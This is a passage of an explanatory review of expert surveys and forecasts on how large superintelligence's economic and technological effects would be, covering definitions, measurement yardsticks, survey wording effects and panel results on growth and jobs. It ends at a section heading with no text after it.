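# How large the effects of superintelligence would be: expert estimates, arguments and the record of past forecasts

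## What would count as a large effect, and larger than whose expectation?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far surpass people, and even large organisations of people, at nearly all mental work. Researchers, economists and forecasters disagree about how much it would change the world. Some expect a modest rise in productivity, some a change on the scale of electricity, and some decades of technical progress in a few years. Part of this disagreement is real, but the rest arises because people use the same word for different machines, measure different things, or compare their forecasts with different expectations.

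### Which machine?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a nearer milestone than superintelligence, is AI that does roughly the full range of human mental work about as well as people do. More precise definitions vary widely. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), requires the performance of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the spring 2026 results of a regular expert panel, sets a much higher standard. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

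Surveys of AI researchers often use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. It defines HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including physical work such as wiring a house. A system that matched the best lawyers at four times their price could therefore meet the cost condition for AGI above and still fall short of HLMI. The definition requires only that such machines be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts them.

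Even the term HLMI has different definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, defines it for its main sample as machines that beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses it for AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, which excludes physical work such as wiring a house.

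Small differences in wording can change the answers a lot. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about HLMI and others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. But the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the full automation group first had to think through particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Some respondents may also have forecast when machines would be adopted, despite being told to ignore adoption.

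Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in which humans they compare the machine with. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, describe a system whose cognitive abilities surpass those of human beings in virtually all domains. Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with an imagined organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform that group and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. (Without the 2010 limit, the experts could build a superintelligence and let it do the work.) A machine slightly better than the best individual in every field would pass the first test but might well fail the second. Genewein and colleagues state that even a system that passed the second test would be neither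 omniscient nor omnipotent.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, the term "transformative AI" originally meant AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Transformative AI would therefore have large effects by definition, but superintelligence might or might not be transformative.

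### Size, date and value

In most discussions of superintelligence, people mix up three questions: when it will arrive, how much it will change, and whether the change will be good. Any combination of answers is possible. For example, someone may think superintelligence is a century away and would change everything, or that it is five years away and would matter about as much as the internet.

A large effect can also be good or bad: an end to most disease and an end to humanity would both be enormous. Of the researchers who answered Grace and colleagues' question on the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Averaging "good" and "bad" votes would make these researchers look as if they expect little to happen.

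Forecast dates are also hard to compare, because a capability can exist well before it changes anything outside the laboratory. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a system with the capability exists, products and workplaces use it, and its effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. AI researchers usually forecast the first stage and economists the last. The RAND report points out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

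### Yardsticks

**Economic growth** is the most common measure, usually given as the yearly rise in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Growth rates look more similar than they are, so it helps to convert them into doubling times. If output grows by a constant fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Yearly growth | Years to double | Size after 25 years, starting from 1 |
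|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.6 |
| 4% | 18 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 2.6 | about 700 |

The first row is close to what forecasters expect of the United States in ordinary times. The second is about what the country averaged in the boom of 1951 to 1973. The third has no precedent in the world economy, and many writers use it as the threshold for "explosive growth". *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines the term as growth that takes the world's output in some year, after inflation, above 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recoveries from disasters. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 60 and it then recovered to 80, growth in the recovery year would be 33%, but output would still be below its earlier peak.

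GDP leaves out a good deal. It measures what people pay for, so a cure that sells for a few dollars may barely raise it. O'Neill and colleagues, who belong to a school of economics critical of growth as a goal, also consider it a poor guide to wellbeing, arguing that extra income adds little once people have met their needs. Nor would a catastrophe necessarily show up in GDP beforehand, since an economy could grow at an ordinary pace until the year it ended. O'Neill and colleagues plotted the AI futures in the literature as five paths of world GDP per person, one of which was human extinction. The chart shows extinction only as a falling line, which captures the lost output but not the loss of everyone alive.

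**The speed of technical progress** is closer to what many AI researchers have in mind. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, through a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. But progress has no agreed unit. Economists use total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined and has lately grown by about 1% a year in the United States. This captures only the progress that has reached the economy, so AI could prove a hundred famous theorems without changing the figure.

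**The share of work automated** can mean the work machines are able to do or the work they actually do. Forecasters often measure the second by labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. But participation also falls as a population ages, even without AI. And it can hold steady through extensive automation if displaced people find other work, as happened when machines took over most farm labour.

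**Rank among past technologies** is one way to measure an effect, and the forecaster Nate Silver devised the Technological Richter Scale to do this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, quotes Silver's description of the lower levels: level 1 is like a half-formed thought in the shower, level 4 is an invention that somebody pays for, and level 5 is a commercial success that matters in its own category. Credit cards are at level 7 as a technology of the decade, electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). As with earthquakes, higher levels are much rarer, so the step from 8 to 9 is far bigger than the step from 5 to 6.

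The scale covers effects that GDP misses, but it relies on judgement. It also doesn't measure speed, and electricity took decades to have the effects it is ranked for. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel which level AI will have reached by 2040, so the answers depend on timing as well as size. A low answer may mean that the forecaster expects small effects, or that they expect large ones later, say in 2055.

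**Irreversible outcomes** need a separate measure because the others can't capture them. Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. This measure is all or nothing, so it can't be used to compare futures in which people survive and remain in charge.

### Larger than whose expectation?

To call an effect "larger than expected" is to compare it with a baseline, and several are in use. One is the growth trend. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put the typical forecast of government agencies and private firms for US growth at 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Against that baseline, lasting growth of 2.5% would be a pleasant surprise. Against the expectations of someone who thinks explosive growth likely, it would mean that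 almost nothing had happened. (The official figures may also include some gains from AI already, in which case beating them takes more than it seems.)

Public opinion is a lower baseline than expert opinion, since the public expects less impact from AI than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts do. The median answer in an expert survey is another possible baseline, but it changes over time. The institute's experts and superforecasters raised their ranking of AI within nine months, so any claim that experts underestimate AI needs a date.

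Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate predictions. Most qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Others qualified through strong results on a public forecasting site. Their accuracy tends to persist from year to year, so it is more than luck. But they proved it on questions that resolved fairly soon, and nobody knows whether the skill carries over to an unprecedented technology decades ahead. Sarma and colleagues suspect it may not.

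### Why the average can be far above the middle

A single-number forecast of something uncertain summarizes a range of possible outcomes. The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The mean is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A few unlikely but extreme outcomes can make the mean differ from the median.

Take an invented forecaster who gives a 60% chance that advanced AI leads to growth of 2.5% a year, a 30% chance of 5%, and a 10% chance of 30%. The median is 2.5%, which is also the single most likely outcome. The mean is 6%:

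0.6 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 6

Half of that comes from the one-in-ten case. This person can truthfully say both "I think the effect will probably be modest" and "I expect a large effect on average", and two journalists could write opposite headlines from the same interview.

The gap also depends on which quantity is averaged. Suppose each growth rate lasts for 25 years and the forecaster averages the final size of the economy instead. The most likely result is an economy 1.9 times as large as today's, while the mean is about 73 times as large, nearly all of it from the 10% case. The mean is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of that one small probability, which is a reason to look at the full distribution before quoting either figure.

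The same thing happens across a group of people. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or similar disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Economic surveys usually report medians. Karger and colleagues' main growth figures are medians of each person's middle estimate, so everyone above the midpoint could switch to 30% growth without changing the result. This keeps extreme answers from distorting the figure, but it also means the median could be near the historical trend even if some respondents expected explosive growth.

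### Forecasts with an "if"

An ordinary forecast of growth in 2050 depends on both how capable the forecaster expects AI to be and what they think AI that capable would do to the economy. A conditional forecast isolates the forecaster's view of the economic effects by specifying how capable AI will be. Karger and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then asked how likely each scenario was and what would happen to growth and employment in each. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, ran a similar small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much progress would accelerate if certain hypothetical developments occurred (METR 2025).

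In another invented case, someone gives rapid AI progress a 20% chance, and expects 7% growth with it and 2% without it. This person doubts that AI will progress rapidly, but thinks the effects would be very large if it did. A reader who saw only their overall average of 3% could mistake them for a sceptic about AI's effects.

The difference between the "if" and "if not" answers is not purely the effect of AI, because a world with rapid AI progress probably differs in other ways too. It may be more peaceful or have cheaper energy, and either would raise growth even without AI. Karger and colleagues make the same reservation about their own comparison of scenarios.

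A conditional forecast also applies only to the scenario it assumes. In Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them today, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. That is demanding, but less so than outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts at virtually everything. An economist's growth figure for that scenario is therefore a forecast about very capable AI, and applying it to superintelligence takes a further argument.

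## How dramatic a change do AI researchers expect?

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) traces polls of AI researchers back to 1972, when the British computer scientist Donald Michie questioned 67 of them. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. Later polls have mostly asked when machines will catch up with people. A few also asked what would happen after that, and those answers are the most direct evidence of how large a change researchers expect.

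### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom, both philosophers at Oxford, ran a poll in 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI as a machine able to match a typical person in most professions, a much lower bar than the "every task" definition that Grace and colleagues used. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to give the probability that some machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of its arrival. The median answers were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30 years.

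The poll went to 549 people in four groups, and 170 of them (31%) replied. One group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where many were critical of claims that progress would be easy. Another had attended two Oxford conferences on AGI and its risks. The other two were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most cited living authors in the field.

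| | All | Philosophy and theory | AGI conferences | Greek association | Top 100 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies (response rate) | 170 (31%) | 43 (49%) | 72 (65%) | 26 (10%) | 29 (29%) |
| **Superintelligence after HLMI, median** | | | | | |
| Within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Within 30 years | 75% | 60% | 90% | 55% | 50% |
| **Long-run impact of HLMI, mean** | | | | | |
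| Extremely good | 24% | 17% | 28% | 31% | 20% |
| Good on balance | 28% | 24% | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| Roughly neutral | 17% | 23% | 12% | 20% | 19% |
| Bad on balance | 13% | 17% | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| Extremely bad | 18% | 18% | 24% | 6% | 8% |

The overall figure of 75% depends heavily on the AGI conferences, which supplied 42% of the replies. Müller and Bostrom, who organised one of those conferences, describe the participants as committed to the view that the field should return to the goal of general intelligence. The most cited authors gave superintelligence within 30 years a 50% chance. Their estimate is probably a better guide to mainstream technical opinion at the time, though it comes from only 29 people.

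The groups also disagreed about whether the outcome would be good. On average, the philosophy group put the probability of an "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" outcome at 18% and the AGI group put it at 24%, while the other two groups put it at 6% and 8%.

These answers also give some indication of how large the expected effects are, whether good or bad. The probabilities of "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes add up to 42% for the whole sample, 52% for the AGI conferences and 28% for the top authors. The "neutral" row is harder to interpret, because it could mean that little happens or that large gains and large losses cancel out.

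### Ten times faster

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2016 and 2022 it surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents, and the 2022 survey had 738, a response rate of 17%. The 2023 survey, which Grace and colleagues report, added four publication venues and drew 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

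Three sets of questions bear on how much would change. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the wording:

- Assuming HLMI exists at some point, how likely is it to make technology advance dramatically faster worldwide, within 2 years and within 30? (The question offers "a factor of ten" as an example.)
- On the same assumption, how likely is machine intelligence that is "vastly better than humans at all professions", meaning vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, within 2 years and within 30?
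- How likely is the argument for an intelligence explosion, with progress more than ten times faster in under five years, to be broadly correct?

The median answers barely moved in seven years, as Grace and colleagues show.

| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
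| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Intelligence explosion argument broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| People answering each question | 213–232 | 339–386 | 281–299 |

If progress became ten times faster and stayed that way, thirty years' worth would take three years. So the typical researcher in these surveys thinks an enormous change is likely in the decades after HLMI but unlikely in the first two years. Grace and colleagues put it slightly differently, writing that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration but gave the possibility substantial credence.

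The first question's wording is looser than its label, "explosive progress". Tenfold is only an example, so someone who expected a fourfold increase and considered that dramatic could also answer 80%. The thirty-year window is also long enough to include both an abrupt jump in the third year and a slow climb that reaches tenfold in the twenty-ninth, which would be very different to live through.

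A median of "about even" on the third question conceals a wide split. In 2022, 46% of respondents thought the argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be correct, 21% chose the middle option, and 33% thought it likely or quite likely. Both ends had thinned slightly since 2016: "quite unlikely" went from 25% to 20% and "quite likely" from 12% to 7%. (Whether the argument is sound depends on models of the feedback loop, which these surveys did not examine.)

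Over the same period, the combined forecast for the year by which HLMI would have an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and researchers seem to have concluded from them that HLMI was closer without changing their view of what would follow. That fits with treating date and size as separate questions, but the stability is weaker evidence than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at exactly 20% while many individual answers change, and each 2023 median comes from about 300 people rather than 2,778.

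The answers about "vastly better" machines are also odd. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls the 2023 results "full of contradictions" in *AI Impacts Survey*, objects that these answers make no sense. By definition, HLMI already does every task better and more cheaply than any human worker. A respondent who answers 60% is therefore giving a 40% chance that, after thirty more years with such machines available for research, AI will be neither vastly more capable than people nor vastly cheaper. Computing costs alone have fallen a great deal over most thirty-year periods. Someone could defend the answer by expecting progress to run into hard limits, or by setting a very high bar for "vastly". But many respondents may also have been picturing something less capable than the definition requires.

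### Good, bad or both

AI Impacts asked almost all its respondents how good or bad the long-run impact of HLMI would be, using nearly the same five options as Müller and Bostrom. In 2022 the mean probabilities were 24% for extremely good, 26% for on balance good, 18% for neutral, 17% for on balance bad and 14% for extremely bad. The two extremes add up to 38%, close to the 42% in Müller and Bostrom's poll.

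The medians for the same question were 10%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, which add up to only 60%. Reporting only the medians therefore makes researchers' expectations look less dramatic than they are.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Between the two surveys, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. The share of respondents who put the probability at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

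### Newer surveys

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 with 1,580 researchers who had published at top AI venues. It released the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. This survey is the newest in the series, and its headline findings concern timing and danger more than the size of the change.

In a larger survey from the same summer, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", because they thought probability questions hid the diversity of opinion in the field. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers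 tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence.

That conclusion is stronger than the question supports. A person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The question was also about AI in general, so a respondent who thought superintelligence would transform everything in 2060 had no particular reason to mention it. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, which suggests that many researchers do take very capable AI seriously, although the survey didn't define AGI. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

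O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey that comes closer to measuring how large an effect researchers expect. Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw the technology's risks and benefits, and 41% saw both as high, compared with 21% of the public.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 what speed of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower than the current speed and 38% chose faster. The difference may reflect a real shift towards caution, but the 2023 question did not offer stopping as an option. Support for a slowdown also does not show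 how large a change researchers expect, because it could come from fear of a vast change or from concern that society is handling a moderate one badly.

Staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, expect faster change from AI than the US public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues surveyed both groups for *The AI expectations gap* (2026). By 2030, 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

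The two groups agreed much more closely about the effects of such abilities. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The gap between the groups, at least on unemployment, therefore seems to come mostly from different beliefs about how capable AI will be. Anthropic's staff know the systems well but also have a stake in the company's success, and not all of them are researchers.

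### How much the wording matters

The best-known problem with the AI Impacts surveys is the gap of about 70 years between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, 2047) and full automation of labor (2116). Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than 60 years in all three surveys. Even specialists mix up the definitions. Sarma and colleagues, for example, attribute Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI to the AI Impacts survey when they describe this gap.

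The gap affects when researchers expect a large change much more than whether they expect one. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and, whenever it arrives, an 80% chance of dramatically faster progress within 30 years of its arrival. They must then give dramatically faster progress at least a 40% chance (0.5 × 0.8) by 2077. If they instead give HLMI a 50% chance by 2116, the same reasoning gives at least 40% by 2146.

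The difference between the questions may also have indirectly affected estimates of the size of the change. The full automation group had to think through particular jobs and name one likely to be among the last automated. The largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field. People who were asked about "every task" had no such prompts and may have imagined a system that excels at desk work but can't perform surgery. If so, they answered the questions about what follows HLMI with a weaker system in mind than the one defined, and their estimates might otherwise have been higher.

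A subtler change of wording also moves the dates. In 2023, half the respondents were asked by when there would be a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of HLMI. The other half were asked how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 or 40 years. The even-odds date was 17 years away in answers to the first question and 34 years away in answers to the second, although both questions ask for points on the same curve and should give similar results. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so the familiar 2047 date gives the two equal weight.

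Answers about extinction were inconsistent in a different way. The median probability that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%. The median was 10% when the question asked for the probability that this would happen *because humans could not control the AI*, which can't be more likely because it is only one of the ways it could happen. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the difference could be noise, since different people answered each version, or could come from the common tendency to find a more detailed story more plausible. The medians were the same in 2023 with much larger samples, which makes noise unlikely.

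The questions on faster progress have been tested less and may well have their own bias. The first suggests a factor of ten, and the third gives the argument for an intelligence explosion without any argument against it. Respondents with no firm view might choose a number near ten, or agree with the argument, because they have just read it in the question.

### Who answers, and what critics say

Most people who receive these surveys don't reply. Sarma and colleagues warn that those who do may be unusually optimistic about the field's potential. People who find the subject silly have little reason to reply, and the same is true of busy researchers at leading laboratories.

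Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague so that interest in AI risk would not decide who took part, and they offered $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. They also looked for signs of response bias and found none large enough to change the results much. The journal version adds that most groups responded at similar rates. The respondents therefore resemble the people invited in ways that can be checked, but two researchers with the same job and background may still hold opposite views about superintelligence, and only one may reply.

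Low response is a bigger problem for the largest survey. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, without offering payment, and reported a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed were 4.3% of the number invited. They acknowledge that respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

O'Donovan and colleagues raise a broader objection to the AI Impacts surveys. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a similar complaint, that the framing of the questions promotes the idea of an existential threat.

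Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that everyone who completed the survey answered two of four differently worded questions about outcomes similar to extinction. Three of the four had a median of 5% and the other 10%, so the finding does not depend on how any one question was worded. The reply answers the deeper objection less well, because all four questions require people to put a percentage on catastrophe.

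In a 2023 experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI, and the answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was worded. Estimates were far lower when people first saw example odds of other rare events. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers to some extent, but think it is unlikely to be as extreme. Their respondents have more quantitative training, and those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers.

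The objection has less force against the forecasts of faster progress. People have trouble putting numbers on rare events, but an answer of 80% doesn't describe a rare event, and it is hard to see how wording alone could produce it if researchers generally expected small effects. Different wording could easily move the figure to 60% or 90%, though, so the exact percentages deserve little trust.

AI researchers know what AI can do, but global technological progress also depends on factories, regulators, clinical trials and investment. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents may lack expertise in such non-technical factors and have no unusual skill at forecasting. AI has already performed several tasks much earlier than the respondents predicted.

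## What do panels of forecasters and economists expect?

Two recent projects surveyed economists, policy researchers and superforecasters as well as AI researchers. One follows the same people from month to month, and the other has detailed questions about growth and jobs. The projects share several researchers and some questions, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

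### The monthly panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first project, a panel known as LEAP that began in mid-2025 with 339 experts and is due to run for three years. Its members answer a new survey every month, as do separate groups of superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so its results can show whether they have changed their minds. Most surveys of AI experts draw a new sample each time, so a change in the average may only mean that different people replied.

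The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. Karger and colleagues report that 54 of the 68 economists who first joined were professors, and that 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

One of LEAP's questions uses Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Panellists do not pick a single level. They give the probability that AI will have reached each level of impact by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, published these averages from its survey of April and May 2026:

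| | Level 7 or below | Level 8, like electricity | Level 9, like agriculture | Level 10, like the rise of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30% | 35% | 24% | 11% |
| Superforecasters | 34.5% | 34% | 23% | 8.5% |

Experts think AI is as likely to surpass electricity by 2040 as to match it. They consider level 8, the level of electricity, the most likely single level, which is why summaries tend to report that experts compare AI to electricity. They also give the two higher levels a combined 35% chance.

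The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The level superforecasters chose most often rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026.

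These shifts may be larger than they look, because a mean level treats all steps on the scale as equal and the higher ones are much bigger. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level. Anyone who moves that far in nine months probably had no firm view to begin with, so the average is more informative than any one person's answer.

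In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance of it by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of agreed AGI by 2039, well below the 35% chance of level 9 or 10 by 2040. The comparison is rough because it mixes medians with averages, but it suggests that some panellists think AI could rival agriculture in importance without reaching AGI, or at least before their colleagues agree that it has. Most of the probability on the Richter scale therefore concerns AI well short of superintelligence.

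The public expects AI to have the smallest effect and is also the least hopeful about it. Only 42% expect AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

LEAP's first survey also described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI reviews scientific literature as well as a capable PhD student, and does about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
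- **Moderate progress:** AI does almost all software jobs of up to five days. Automated laboratories make rapid but not revolutionary advances, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI can surpass the best human minds and workers, and finishes years of research in days, weeks or months.

The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. For rapid progress, the average expert answered 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the figure is a predicted share of panellists.

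Two panellists, Ann and Ben, might both answer 23% for different reasons. Ann is sure that progress will end up a little below the border between moderate and rapid, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. The same answer can therefore mean either no chance or a 23% chance that the panel's verdict will be rapid progress. Similarly, a candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

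The blogger titotal explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. In the corrected version, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute asked about panellists' choices because nobody can objectively measure which scenario has come true, but it can count votes and reward people who predicted them well.

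The error probably had little effect on the number. In February 2026, LEAP's members took a shortened version of Karger and colleagues' survey, which asks for probabilities directly, and the median expert gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance.

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, and that the survey offered no slower option. One commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out that users of the forecasting site Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Panellists were told to choose the closest match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. But calling such advances "slow" may have made them look like the least progress possible.

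The scenario looks easier to reach in software. By May 2026, the best model METR had tested succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about three hours, close to what LEAP's experts expected for the end of the year. If robots arrive late and software advances early, a single label for "AI progress" will describe the overall result poorly.

### Growth and jobs under rapid progress

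Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. They used the same three scenarios, but asked for the probability that each would be an expert panel's most common choice. (They also showed respondents LEAP's earlier averages, which may have influenced the answers.)

They invited 4,866 experts, but only about 3% finished the survey, which took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour. After checking eligibility, they kept 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Of the economists, 43 worked on growth and technology, 24 worked on AI and only 2 came from a list of well-known names.

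The table gives the main results for the United States. "Overall" forecasts take every scenario into account, and "AI experts" combines the company and policy groups. The first row is an average and the rest are medians.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Yearly growth 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
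| Yearly growth 2025–2029, if rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Yearly growth 2045–2049, if rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation in 2050, if rapid | 55% | 54% | 55% | 58% |

Economists and AI experts together gave a median growth forecast of 4.0% for 2045–2049 if AI progresses rapidly. No group's median is close to the 30% that would count as explosive growth, but a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10% or more.

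The forecasts for work are more dramatic. Labour force participation was 62% in early 2026, so 55% would be a fall of 7 percentage points. Some of that would happen anyway as the population ages. Under slow progress, economists expect 59.2%, a fall of 2.8 points. Karger and colleagues attribute the other 4.2 points to AI. That would mean about 11 million fewer people in the labour force, based on today's 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, which they round to 10 million.

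If progress is rapid, economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, up from 71% in 2023. They expect the middle household to earn $100,000 a year after inflation in that case, compared with $93,000 in their overall forecast. That gain of about 7% would be much smaller than the gain for the economy as a whole.

The differences between groups are less solid than they look in the table. North American and highly experienced economists replied less often than others, so Karger and colleagues gave their answers more weight. Without this weighting, economists' forecasts for rapid progress would be 4.0% growth instead of 3.5%, and 58% participation instead of 55%. The weighting therefore reduced the expected effect on growth and increased the expected effect on work.

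The mix of experts also affects the forecast. When LEAP's members answered the same questions in February 2026, the experts' median forecast was 5.0% growth in 2045–2049 under rapid progress. LEAP's economists forecast 4.0%, but they made up 23% of its experts, compared with 57% in the main study. The finding that experts expect 4% growth therefore depends partly on how many of them were economists.

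### Does the rapid scenario describe superintelligence?

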